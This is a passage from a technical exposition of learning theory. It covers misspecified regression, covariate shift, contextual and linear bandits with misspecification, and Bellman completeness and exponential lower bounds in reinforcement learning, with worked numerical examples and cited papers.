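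The earlier problem of telling two coins apart is an example. Let F contain only the constants 0 and 1, and let the label be 1 with probability 0.51. The regression function is the constant 0.51, which is not in F. The best member of F is the constant 1, with an expected loss of 0.49, compared with 0.51 for the constant 0. The constant 0 therefore has an excess loss of 0.02, which is the squared distance between the two constants, 1, plus the cross term, −0.98. If the fast-rate bound applied, 2,500 examples would keep ERM's excess loss below 0.0198 with probability 99%, so ERM would return the constant 0 at most 1% of the time. But it returns the constant 0 about 16% of the time, as in the coin problem.

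How much this matters depends on how far F is from f*. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that some function f̄ in F lies within ε of f* at every input. The variance of the loss difference between f and f̄ is then at most 8 times its mean plus 16ε², and least squares satisfies

E[(f̂ − f*)²] ≤ 3ε² + 56 ln(|F|/δ)/(3n).

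The fast rate therefore holds until the error reaches the order of ε². The slow rate applies only when the goal is to match the best member of F more closely than that.

### Convex classes and mixtures

A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Straight lines form a convex class, since the average of two lines is a line. A finite class with more than one function is never convex.

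In a convex class, the cross term cannot be negative. For any f in F and any t between 0 and 1, the mixture f₀ + t(f − f₀) is also in F, so its loss is at least that of f₀. Written out, this means that

2t·E[(f − f₀)(f₀ − f*)] + t²·E[(f − f₀)²] ≥ 0.

Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero shows that the cross term is at least zero. The excess loss of f is then at least E[(f − f₀)²], which restores the link between variance and mean even though F does not contain f*. Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius (2022) explain in *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* that the classical theory of fast rates relies on this link, called the Bernstein condition.

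Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998) showed in *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss* that if a class is convex and has finite pseudodimension (a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions), a learner needs on the order of (ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples to come within ε of the best member. If the class is not convex and the learner must return one of its members, it needs at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² examples.

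The proof of the lower bound contained a mistake, which Mendelson and Williamson pointed out in *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes* (2002). *Correction to “The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss”* (2008) confirmed the error and narrowed the claim. The bound holds for finite-dimensional classes, and for any class that is still non-convex when restricted to some finite set of inputs. The second condition covers all the examples in the 1998 paper, including neural networks that combine a fixed number of threshold units.

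The lower bound applies to the worst-case target. Mendelson and Williamson show that a non-convex class still has fast rates for most targets, with rate constants that depend on the target's distance from the nearest point that has two equally good approximations in the class. In the coin problem, that point is 0.5. If the label were 1 with probability 0.9, the constant predictor 0 would have an excess loss of 0.8, and a few dozen examples would be enough to reject it.

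A learner that may return a function outside F can avoid the slow rate. In the coin problem, predicting the fraction of 1s in the sample gives a loss of about 0.25, far below the 0.49 of the best member, and the learner never needs to decide which constant is better. Audibert's star algorithm turns this into a general method:

1. Run least squares over F to obtain f̂.
2. Run least squares again over all mixtures λf̂ + (1 − λ)f, where f is any member of F and λ lies between 0 and 1.

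With high probability, the star function's excess loss is of order log|F|/n, whereas Kanade and colleagues note that a proper learner over a finite class can guarantee only 1/√n. They explain the improvement with a lemma by Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan, which shows that on every sample the star function fits better than the best member f₀ by at least an eighteenth of the average squared distance between the two. A star function far from f₀ therefore has a much lower empirical loss than f₀, and this margin offsets the larger fluctuations that come with this distance. Vijaykumar (2021), in *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation*, extends the approach from squared loss to other losses, including logistic loss.

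A progressive mixture, which averages the members of F with weights that favour those that have predicted well so far, is less reliable. Its expected excess loss is of order log|F|/n, but Audibert showed that its excess loss can be much larger on an unlucky sample. According to *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning* (2016), no such rule can guarantee better than √(log(1/δ)/n) with probability 1 − δ. Both results can hold because a mixture can beat every member of F, which makes its excess loss negative. Large gains on some samples can then offset large losses on others when the excess loss is averaged.

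### When the inputs change

All of these guarantees are for new inputs from the same distribution as the sample. Under covariate shift, the predictor is used on inputs from a different distribution, but the relation between input and label stays the same.

With unlimited data, least squares returns the function f in F that minimizes E[(f − f*)²] over the training inputs. This function is called the projection of f* onto F. Suppose f*(x) = x², F is the set of straight lines, and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The covariance of x and x² and the variance of x are both 1/12, so the best slope is 1. The intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, so the fitted line is x − 1/6. Its mean squared error is 1/180. At x = 1 the line predicts 5/6 instead of 1, a squared error of 1/36, which is five times the mean.

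If this line is used on inputs between 0.9 and 1, its mean squared error is 0.015, nearly three times its training error. The class contains a far better line for those inputs, approximately 1.9x − 0.902, whose mean squared error is 0.0000006. More training data would not help the learner find that line, because it fits the training distribution poorly. At x = 2, outside the training range, the fitted line has a squared error of 4.7, or 845 times its training average. If F contained all quadratics, least squares would converge to x², and these errors would disappear.

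*Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, 2024) describes the standard correction, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000. The learner multiplies the loss on each training example by the density ratio, which is how common that input is in use relative to training. The weighted average then estimates the loss in use. In the example, inputs above 0.9 have weight 10 and all others have weight 0, so the fit converges to the better line but uses only a tenth of the sample.

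This correction requires at least a sample of the inputs the learner will face, and errors in the estimated density ratio carry over to the fitted function. Kato and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a separate estimate of the regression function, and their method converges to the right answer if either estimate does.

### How misspecification grows with the density ratio

Amortila and colleagues ask what a learner can do when it knows nothing about the inputs in use except that the density ratio never exceeds some number C. If F contains f*, the error in use is at most C times the training error, so it is of order C·log|F|/n. A density ratio of 100 therefore requires about a hundred times as much data for the same error bound.

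If F contains only a function f̄ within ε of f* at every input, the same argument multiplies the misspecification too. The guarantee for least squares becomes

C·ε² + C·log(|F|/δ)/n,

up to constants. The first term does not shrink with more data. Yet f̄ has a squared error of at most ε² under any inputs, so F contains a function that avoids the factor C. Amortila and colleagues call the problem misspecification amplification, and prove with a class of two functions that least squares cannot always escape it.

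Take ε = 0.05 and C = 100. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and f* is 0.5 everywhere. The class has two candidates. The first, f̄, predicts 0.55 everywhere. The second predicts 0.99 on inputs below 0.01 and exactly 0.5 on the rest. The training error is 0.0025 for f̄ and 0.49²/100, or 0.0024, for the second candidate, so least squares chooses the second with enough data. If every test input lies below 0.01, the second candidate's squared error is 0.24, which is 96 times that of f̄.

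Mixing the functions does not solve the problem. When the second candidate's error is raised slightly to make the two training errors equal, the star algorithm settles on an even mixture, whose error in use is about 30ε². Minimizing the largest error on the sample instead of the average fails when labels are noisy. Suppose there is only one input, its label is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and the candidates are 1/4 and 1/2. Once the sample contains a 1, the largest error is 3/4 for the correct candidate and 1/2 for the other, so the learner chooses 1/2.

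Misspecification error can also grow when the learner chooses its own inputs. In bandits with d features, it can grow by a factor of √d, and in reinforcement learning it can grow through repeated Bellman backups.

### Disagreement-based regression

In the two-function example, the bad candidate wins by being slightly more accurate on 99% of inputs, which outweighs its large error on the rest. The remedy that Amortila and colleagues propose, disagreement-based regression, ignores small differences. For two functions f and g, let W(x) be 1 if their predictions at x differ by at least a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The learner chooses the f in F that minimizes

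max over g in F of (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ)[(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²].

The learner thus compares each candidate with every other member of F, using only the inputs where the two clearly disagree. With τ = 3ε = 0.15, the two functions in the example clearly disagree only on inputs below 0.01. On those inputs, f̄ has a squared error of 0.0025 and the other function has 0.24, so the learner chooses f̄.

The method works in general because of a property that holds at each input separately. Wherever f differs from f̄ by at least 2ε, f is at least ε away from f*, so it cannot be closer to f* than f̄ is. No function can therefore compensate for a large error in one region with small gains elsewhere. The learner does not know which function is f̄, but f̄ is among the competitors, so the chosen function must do almost as well as f̄ wherever they clearly disagree. This gives the bound

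17ε² + O(C·log(|F|/δ)/n).

The chosen function's squared error is below 16ε² wherever the function is within 4ε of f*. The bound's remaining ε² and second term account for the error on all other inputs. The density ratio now multiplies only the term that shrinks with more data.

The 17 is an approximation factor, the multiple of the best achievable error that the bound still allows with unlimited data. Setting τ = 2ε reduces it to 10, but the second term then shrinks only as 1/√n. Nobody knows the best possible factor. When C is 5 or less, the bound of 3Cε² for ordinary least squares is smaller than 17ε², so the new method has a better guarantee only for larger shifts.

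The learner does not need to know ε in advance. It can try a series of thresholds, each twice the last, and for each one keep the functions that score well. It then finds the lowest threshold at which some function scores well both there and at every higher threshold, and returns such a function. The guarantee is essentially the same as if ε were known.

The other assumptions are harder to remove. The theorem covers finite classes with bounded predictions and labels, and it requires f̄ to be close to f* at every input. Closeness on average over the training inputs is not enough. If F contained only the bad function from the example, it would meet that weaker condition, but any proper learner would have to return the bad function.

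Disagreement-based regression is also hard to compute. The filter W jumps between 0 and 1, so the objective is neither smooth nor convex, and a direct search over a million functions would involve about half a trillion pairs. Amortila and colleagues list several open problems, including a faster procedure, infinite classes, other loss functions, and how often amplification causes harm in practice. No later work appears to have extended the method itself, though research on related problems continues with other notions of misspecification. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025), for example, studies covariate shift when f* lies outside the class because it is less regular than the functions in it.

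## Why do bandit methods assume that the class contains the true reward function?

A learner that picks its own actions also determines which data it collects, so each change in its behaviour shifts the distribution of its inputs. The contextual bandit is the simplest problem of this kind. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a context x, picks one of K actions and sees only that action's reward, which is between 0 and 1. The learner's regret is the expected reward of the best action in each context minus that of the action it picked, added up over all rounds. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

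Contexts such as medical histories rarely repeat, so the learner cannot try every action in every context. It needs a class F of reward functions to predict rewards in one context from results in another. In the earlier treatment example, F contains one reward function for each of the eleven cut-offs. Suppose that each context is a number between 0 and 1, that an untreated patient recovers half of the time, and that a treated patient recovers 90% of the time at or above the cut-off and 10% of the time below it. If treatment keeps failing at 0.55 and F contains the true reward function f*, the true cut-off must be above 0.55, so the learner need not try treatment at 0.2. Without realizability, the learner could not rule out treatment at 0.2, because it might work there even though it fails at 0.55.

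### Turning predictions into exploration

A learner that always picks the action with the highest predicted reward may never discover that it has underrated another one. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, solve this problem with an algorithm called SquareCB, which uses a rule that Abe and Long proposed in 1999 for linear models. Let f̂(x, a) be the predicted reward of action a, and let b be the action with the highest prediction. SquareCB picks every other action a with probability

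p(a) = 1/(K + γ(f̂(x, b) − f̂(x, a)))

and picks b with the remaining probability. The rule is known as inverse gap weighting, and a larger γ means less exploration.

Suppose there are three actions with predicted rewards 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and γ is 30. The second action has probability 1/(3 + 3), or 1/6, and the third has 1/(3 + 12), or 1/15, which leaves 23/30 for the first. If the predictions are correct, this exploration reduces the expected reward by 0.1/6 + 0.4/15, or about 0.04 per round. With γ = 300, the two probabilities fall to 1/33 and 1/123, and the reduction falls to about 0.006.

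The predictions come from an online regression algorithm, which predicts each reward before seeing it. Its total squared loss must be at most Reg more than that of the best function in F. For a finite class, some algorithm achieves Reg = 2 ln|F|. If F contains f*, the square-loss identity then bounds the total squared distance between the predictions and f*, on the actions the learner picked, by an amount of the same order as Reg. This bound holds however the learner picked the actions.

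What remains is to connect prediction error to regret. Write a* for the best action in the current context and g for its predicted gap, f̂(x, b) − f̂(x, a*). The regret of one round is the sum of three terms:

- the predicted cost of exploring, which is at most (K − 1)/γ;
- the average amount by which f̂ overrates the picked action, which is at most 1/γ + (γ/4)·E[(f̂ − f*)²];
- the amount by which f̂ underrates a*, minus g.

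For any error z and any probability p, z ≤ 1/(γp) + γpz²/4. We apply this to the error at a* with p = p(a*). If a* is not b, then 1/(γp) equals K/γ + g, and the gap g cancels. If a* is b, then g is zero and p is at least 1/K, so 1/(γp) is at most K/γ. The round's regret is therefore at most 2K/γ plus γ/2 times the expected squared error on the picked action. Foster and Rakhlin's sharper calculation gives γ/4 instead of γ/2.

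Suppose the third action in the example really has a mean reward of 0.8. The learner then loses about 0.11 per round. But it picks that action once in 15 rounds, and each time the prediction has a squared error of 0.25. If the total squared error can't exceed 28, the mistake can last for only about 110 picks, or 1,700 rounds.

Summing over rounds and choosing γ of order √(KT/Reg) gives regret of order √(KT·Reg), which is √(KT ln|F|) for a finite class. With three actions, a million functions and δ = 0.01, the theorem sets γ to about 30 for 10,000 rounds. The regret bound, including constants, is then about 6,800, or 0.68 per round, which is too large to be very informative. For a million rounds, the bound is about 68,000, or less than 0.07 per round.

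SquareCB needs a regression algorithm whose guarantee holds when actions are chosen adaptively, and Foster and Rakhlin left open whether ordinary regression on a stored batch of data would be enough. Qin and Zhang (2026) report in *Taming the Monster Every Context* that Simchi-Levi and Xu later showed it is enough when contexts are drawn independently from one distribution, with only about log T refits. Qin and Zhang extend this approach to large action sets, assuming realizability in their main results and treating misspecified rewards as a variant.

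### What realizability cannot buy

In classification, when the class contains a perfect rule, error falls at a rate of 1/m instead of 1/√m, where m is the number of examples. Bandits do not get the same speedup, even if rewards have no noise and the best action is far better than the rest. Foster and Rakhlin prove that some class of at most √(2T) functions, with two actions and a gap of 1/4, forces regret of at least √T/16 over T rounds.

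A small example shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and 100 contexts, each of which appears 100 times. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 2 gives 1/4 in every context except possibly one, where it gives 3/4. The class of such reward functions has only 101 members. Trying action 2 once in every context loses about 25 in total reward, and ignoring it in the exceptional context also loses 25. A learner that saw both rewards after each round would make at most one mistake.

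The eluder dimension measures this difficulty. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, two functions in F nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but differ by more than a set tolerance on that input. In the example, the function with its exception in context 57 agrees with the function that has no exception until the learner tries action 2 there, so the eluder dimension is 100, although ln|F| is only 4.6. For linear functions of d features, the values at d independent inputs determine every prediction exactly, and with a tolerance the dimension is larger than d by only a logarithmic factor.

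Optimistic algorithms pick the action with the highest reward that the data still allow. Their regret bounds depend on the eluder dimension, which limits how often the chosen action can turn out much worse than predicted. When this dimension is large, their regret can be proportional to |F|, the number of functions in the class. Foster and Rakhlin regarded a bounded eluder dimension as a strong assumption, known to hold mainly for linear and generalized linear models and for small sets of contexts. Li has since shown that a version of the dimension for policies can be small even for classes that no low-dimensional family of linear classifiers can represent.

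### If every reward function is slightly wrong

Now suppose that F lacks f* but contains a function f̄ within ε of it for every context and action. Foster and Rakhlin show that SquareCB, with γ adjusted for ε, has expected regret of at most

2√(KT·Reg) + 5ε√K·T.

The second term grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per round no longer shrinks to zero.

The factor √K appears because the learner sees errors only on the actions it picks. Since f̄ itself may have a squared error of ε² in every round, regression may never correct an average squared error of that size. With K = 100 and ε = 0.01, an action picked once in a hundred rounds can have an error of 0.1 and add only ε² = 0.0001 to the average squared error. The learner may therefore underrate the best action by ε√K, which is 0.1 here. In this case the theorem allows a loss of 0.5 per round, fifty times the error of f̄.

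Setting γ this way requires knowing ε, which the learner cannot estimate from its data without knowing f*. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* removes this requirement by running several copies of the algorithm, each tuned to a different guess of ε, under a master algorithm that combines them. The combined algorithm's guarantee has the same form as if ε were known.

### Competing with a class of policies

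The agnostic approach needs no model of the rewards. The learner has a class Π of policies and estimates the average reward of each policy by importance weighting. After every round, it credits the picked action with the reward divided by the probability of picking that action, and credits every other action with zero. If it picks an action with probability 1/6 and receives a reward of 1, it credits that action with 6. On average, every action's credit equals its true expected reward, whatever f* is.

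A policy's estimated value is the average credit of the actions it would have picked, so the same data can be used to evaluate every policy in Π. The drawback is higher variance. If the learner explores uniformly, its action matches a given policy's choice in only one round in K on average, so the sample is in effect K times smaller. A union bound over policies then gives an error of order √(K ln|Π|/n) after n such rounds. Exploring first and committing afterwards leads to regret of order T^(2/3). Agarwal and colleagues' 2014 algorithm ILOVETOCONBANDITS instead keeps adjusting a distribution over policies to favour good ones while keeping the estimates of all the others reliable. Its regret is of order √(KT ln|Π|), which is optimal.

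| | SquareCB | ILOVETOCONBANDITS |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts | Arbitrary, even if an adversary picks them | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Rewards | F contains f* | No assumption on their form |
| Computation | One online regression update per round | Repeated search for the best policy on all stored data |
| Benchmark | The best action in every context | The best policy in Π |
| Regret, up to constants | √(KT ln\|F\|) | √(KT ln\|Π\|) |

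Finding the best policy is a classification problem in which some mistakes lose more reward than others. Foster and Rakhlin note that this problem is intractable for most policy classes, so implementations use heuristics. Regression is often easier, since linear models have closed-form solutions and gradient methods can train neural networks.

The benchmarks also differ. In the treatment example, let Π contain the eleven policies that each treat patients at or above a cut-off. Suppose treatment works 90% of the time between 0.3 and 0.8 and 10% of the time elsewhere. The best policy in Π treats everyone at or above 0.3 and has a recovery rate of 62%, while treating only inside the interval would give 70%. An agnostic learner's regret against Π can therefore vanish while its recovery rate stays 8 percentage points below what treating only inside the interval would achieve.

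The agnostic guarantee can also be the stronger one. If treatment works 60% of the time above 0.3, instead of 90%, then treating everyone above 0.3 is still the best possible policy, and it belongs to Π, so the agnostic learner approaches it. But every function in F is now off by at least 0.3 somewhere, so the bound for SquareCB exceeds T.

### A good action among billions

When the number of actions K is in the billions, a regret bound that grows with √K is useless, so the learner needs some structure that relates the actions' rewards. In a linear bandit, each action a has a known vector φ(a) of d features, and its expected reward is θ·φ(a) for an unknown θ. If this linear model holds exactly and rewards have no noise, the learner can determine every action's reward by trying d actions with linearly independent feature vectors.

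Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, discovered how badly this can fail when the linear model is off by a small ε for every action. They proved the result for problems with many steps, but its core is a bandit with one good action:

1. Give each of K actions a feature vector of length 1, so that the inner product of any two different vectors is at most ε in absolute value. Such vectors exist whenever d ≥ 8 ln K/ε².
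2. Let one secret action a* pay 1 and all the others pay 0.
3. Set θ = φ(a*). The linear model then predicts exactly 1 for a* and at most ε in absolute value for every other action.

The model is therefore accurate to within ε everywhere. But the feature vectors would be the same whichever action was the secret one, so the learner can't use them to find it. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) proves that any learner needs (K + 1)/2 tries on average in the worst case, even without noise.

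With 20,000 features and ε = 0.1, the construction allows e^25 (about 72 billion) actions, and the search takes about 36 billion tries. If the rewards were exactly linear, it would take 20,000. Such vectors are common, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, and Du and colleagues point out that almost any random choice of features produces a hard problem.

### Why the loss grows with √d

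The learner can avoid this search if it accepts a larger error. Lattimore and colleagues choose a small set of actions whose features cover all directions well, try each of them, and fit θ by weighted least squares. Let G be the weighted sum of the matrices φ(a)φ(a)ᵀ over these actions. By a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz from 1960, some choice of actions and weights makes φ(c)ᵀG⁻¹φ(c) at most d for every action c. If the bound is 2d instead, about 4d ln ln d + 16 actions are enough, however large K is.

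Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the best linear model is wrong at action a, so that |Δ(a)| ≤ ε. Without noise, the fitted prediction at c differs from that of the best linear model by

Σ ρ(a)Δ(a)·φ(c)ᵀG⁻¹φ(a).

This is at most ε times the weighted average of |φ(c)ᵀG⁻¹φ(a)|. That average is at most the corresponding root mean square, which equals the square root of φ(c)ᵀG⁻¹φ(c) and is therefore at most √(2d). Every prediction is then within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the truth, so the true reward of the action with the highest prediction is within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best action's.

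For 20,000 features, the method tries about 183,000 actions and guarantees a reward within about 402ε of the best. If ε is 0.1, the guarantee is useless because rewards lie between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.001, the method finds an action within about 0.4 of the best. When only one action gives a reward, this means the method finds that action. The construction with nearly orthogonal features cannot produce an ε this small with so few features.

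The number of tries needed grows quickly as the required accuracy increases. Lattimore and colleagues show that, for suitable features, reaching a reward within δ of the best takes at least ½·exp((d − 1)ε²/(8δ²)) tries. With 20,000 features, this lower bound is about 36 billion for δ = 10ε and about 260 for δ = 20ε. The transition from many tries to few happens when δ is on the scale of ε√d, although there is a gap between the upper and lower bounds for δ between 20ε and 402ε.

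Van Roy and Dong (2019) interpret the threshold in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* by noting that features chosen with no knowledge of the rewards can achieve an error of about √(8 ln K/d). An error of that size is therefore no evidence that the features are informative, but an error far below 1/√d is. They use the eluder dimension of linear functions to show that learning is efficient when the error is that small.

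Over T rounds with noisy rewards, Lattimore and colleagues obtain regret of order

√(dT log(KT)) + ε√d·T·log T

with a method that repeatedly estimates θ and eliminates actions that look poor. The bound is tight up to logarithms when K is comparable to T. In supervised learning with the same features, least squares has an average squared error of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d on ε². Large errors on rare inputs hardly matter there, but a bandit learner looks for the action with the highest predicted reward, which may be one of those rare inputs.

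Their method does not adapt easily to action sets that change with the context. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* covers that case and achieves regret of order d√T·log T + ε√d·T without knowing ε. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) covers contexts that follow a Markov chain. The extra regret is again proportional to ε, and knowing ε removes a factor of log T.

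### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

The misspecification term takes a different form when the learner's objective includes a penalty. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an objective common in the fine-tuning of language models, the expected reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence between the learner's policy and a fixed reference policy. A large η means a weak penalty. Under the best policy, each action's probability is proportional to its reference probability times e^(η·reward).

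If every reward estimate may be off by ε, their optimistic algorithm has regret of order

η(D·log(|F|T/δ) + ε²T),

where D is a version of the eluder dimension. The error enters as ε² and not as ε, because a small mistake in the rewards changes the policy only slightly, and near the optimum a slight change costs very little. Suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy picks each half of the time, and η = 1. The best policy picks the first action 73% of the time. If the learner estimates the rewards as 0.9 and 0.1, it picks the first action 69% of the time and loses about 0.0042. Halving both errors reduces the loss to about 0.0010.

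This is consistent with the lower bound for finding a good action among billions, because the penalty changes the learner's benchmark. The example with 72 billion actions shows this when ε = 0.1 and the reference policy picks uniformly. At η = 10, the divergence penalty for concentrating on the one good action exceeds the reward, so the best achievable objective is practically zero and the learner loses almost nothing by missing that action. At η = 50, the best objective is about 0.5, but ηε² is also 0.5, so the guarantee is empty when finding the action matters.

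The algorithm takes ε as an input, though a search over a grid of guesses can replace this input. The theorem also requires that the error be small for every context and action, and that the noise have light tails. Hong and colleagues caution that KL regularization alone may not protect a learner against heavy-tailed reward errors.

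## Is it enough in reinforcement learning that the class contains the optimal value function?

In a Markov decision process, a class of models that contains the true model yields a class of value functions that contains Q*, which in turn yields a class of policies that contains an optimal policy. Foster and Rakhlin point out that the derived classes are never larger than the original. Neither implication holds in reverse. If all rewards are zero, Q* is zero whatever the transitions are, so a class of models can yield Q* without containing the true model. Doubling a nonzero Q* does not change which action is best, so a class whose only member is 2Q* yields an optimal policy but lacks Q*.

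With a horizon of one step, Q* is the reward function of a contextual bandit, and a class that contains it is enough for SquareCB. With many steps, such a class is not enough in general, even if the learner chooses its own experiments.

### Regression on the learner's own estimates

In a bandit, each reward is a noisy sample of the function that the learner wants to know. Over many steps, the learner has no such samples of Q*, because to collect them it would have to play optimally after the first action, and it does not yet know how. Most value-based methods rely instead on the Bellman equation,

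Q*(s, a) = E[r + max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)],

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. Putting any other function f in place of Q* on the right-hand side gives a new function, the Bellman backup of f, written Tf. Least-squares value iteration starts from some f and computes the target r + max f(s′, a′) for each observed transition. It then fits a member of the class F to these targets and repeats the process with the fitted function.

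The average target at (s, a) is (Tf)(s, a), so each fit is a regression problem with regression function Tf. The problem is well specified only if F contains Tf. If F contains Q*, this condition holds when f = Q*, but it may not hold for the learner's intermediate estimates.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, give a two-state example in which the method diverges. The process never ends, so the backup multiplies the next state's value by a discount factor γ below 1. There are no choices to make, all rewards are zero, and both states lead to the second one. The class consists of the functions that assign θ to the first state and 2θ to the second. The true values are zero, so θ = 0 represents them exactly.

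From an estimate θ, the target in both states is 2γθ, since the next state is always the second. Apart from zero, no member of the class has equal values in both states, so the learner chooses the w that minimizes

(w − 2γθ)² + (2w − 2γθ)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w = 6γθ, so each round multiplies θ by 6γ/5. If γ exceeds 5/6, the estimates diverge from every starting point except zero. With γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 1.08, and an initial θ of 1 grows to about 2,200 after 100 rounds.

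This failure occurs even without noise or missing data. Starting from θ = 1, the backup turns the values (1, 2) into (1.8, 1.8), which reduces the largest error from 2 to 1.8. An exact backup always shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. But the best fit to (1.8, 1.8) within the class is (1.08, 2.16), which raises the largest error to 2.16, more than before the backup.

A finite horizon limits the number of rounds but not how much the error can grow in each one. Without discounting, the multiplier is 1.2, so an error of 0.01 in θ at the last step would grow to about 91 over 50 steps.

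### Bellman completeness

The standard remedy is to assume Bellman completeness, which means that the Bellman backup of every function in the class is also in the class. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) states this assumption separately for each step, so the backup of every candidate for step h + 1 must be a candidate for step h. With a finite horizon, completeness implies that the class contains Q*, because the value after the last step is zero, its backup is Q* at the last step, and repeated backups produce Q* at every earlier step.

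In the two-state example, suppose the class instead consists of the functions that assign the same value θ to both states. It still has one parameter and contains the truth. The backup of (θ, θ) is (γθ, γθ), which is in the class, so each fit is exact and the estimates shrink to zero. In general, completeness makes every regression in the sequence well specified, so the fast rates for regression apply to each fit. The learner still needs data that cover the states that matter.

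Adding a single function to a complete class can make it incomplete. For example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete. If we add the function (1, 2), its backup with γ = 0.9 is (1.8, 1.8), which is not in the class. Adding (1.8, 1.8) then requires adding its backup, (1.62, 1.62), and so on without end. By contrast, a class that contains Q* still contains it after any addition. Switching to a larger neural network therefore makes it more plausible that the class contains Q*, but may destroy completeness.

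Some environments guarantee completeness for linear functions. In a low-rank Markov decision process, every transition probability has the form φ(s, a)·μ(s′) and every expected reward the form φ(s, a)·w, where the learner knows the d features φ but not μ or w. The backup of any function f, linear or not, is then

φ(s, a)·(w + Σ μ(s′) max over a′ of f(s′, a′)),

with the sum over next states s′. This is linear in φ. Foster and Rakhlin show that least-squares value iteration with a bonus for unfamiliar feature directions then has regret of order H√(d³T) over T episodes, up to logarithms, however many states there are. The two-state example does not have this form. Both states move to the second with probability 1, which would require both μ = 1 and 2μ = 1.

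### Would a different algorithm succeed?

One algorithm fails on the two-state example, but the data still determine the true value function. With γ = 0.9, the value 2θ of the second state must equal 0.9 × 2θ, which is true only for θ = 0. A learner that checked candidates against the Bellman equation would find this answer immediately.

On other problems, no algorithm can learn efficiently. Consider a game with 30 steps and two actions per step, where each sequence of choices leads to a different ending and only one of the 2^30 endings gives a reward. A class with one model for each possible rewarded ending contains the truth, and the natural logarithm of its size is only about 21. But an episode that ends without a reward rules out just one model, so the learner needs about 540 million episodes on average to find the reward. A bandit would need about a billion actions to be this hard, but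 here two actions per step are enough because each sequence of 30 choices acts like a single bandit action.

Foster and Rakhlin give a general version, adapted from work by Krishnamurthy and colleagues. For any number of states S, there is a class of S models with two actions such that any algorithm has regret of order at least √(min(S, 2^H)·T) on some model in the class, as long as this is below T. The classes of Q-functions and policies derived from these models are no larger, so the result also rules out guarantees based only on the size of a class that contains Q* or an optimal policy.

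### A linear Q* can still be hard to find

The game has no structure that lets the learner generalize from one ending to another. Linearity might provide such structure. Suppose Q*(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ for d known features and an unknown θ. In a noiseless bandit with an exactly linear reward, d tries are enough to determine θ.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, prove that a linear class containing the optimal action-value function is not enough for efficient learning over many steps. Even with a simulator that returns a sample reward and next state for any state and action, a learner needs at least min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H)) queries in the worst case to find a good action, where d is the number of features, H is the horizon and Ω hides constants. This bound is exponential in d or H, whichever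 gives the smaller number, so both must be large for the problem to be hard. Least-squares value iteration finds a policy within δ of the best with about H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² queries, which is polynomial in d for any fixed horizon.

The construction builds on the problem that makes slightly misspecified bandits hard, in which the learner must find one good action among many. Every state now has such a set of actions, and θ is again the feature vector of the secret good action, but the later steps make the linear model exactly right. At the last step, the secret action is better than the others by an exponentially small amount, and this difference grows with each step back towards the start. The only randomness is noise in the final rewards, which hides the difference at the last step. The noise is essential, since Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that when rewards and transitions are deterministic,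 a learner can avoid choosing a suboptimal action more than d times.

*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that a learner without a simulator needs 2^(c·min(d, H)) samples, for some constant c, even when the best action in every state beats the others by a constant gap. The lower bound therefore holds even without the exponentially small difference.

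Their proof uses a set of unit vectors v(1), v(2), and so on, whose inner products with each other are at most 1/6 in absolute value. There is one state and one action for each vector. Let p(i, j) = v(i)·v(j) + 1/3, which lies between 1/6 and 1/2 when i and j differ. The rules are as follows:

- In state i, an ordinary action j pays −p(i, j)/3. With probability p(i, j) the game moves to state j, and otherwise it ends.
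- The secret action k pays p(i, k) and ends the game.
- Action i, a safe option, pays 1/8 and ends the game.

From state j the best choice is the secret action, which is worth p(j, k). An ordinary action j taken in state i is therefore worth

−p(i, j)/3 + p(i, j)·p(j, k) = p(i, j)·(v(j)·v(k)).

This is the inner product of p(i, j)v(j), which the learner knows, and the unknown vector v(k). The same formula gives the secret action its correct value, p(i, k), because v(k)·v(k) = 1. With one extra coordinate for the safe action, Q* is exactly linear. The best action also leads by a constant gap of at least 1/24, because the secret action is worth at least 1/6, the safe action 1/8 and any ordinary action at most 1/12.

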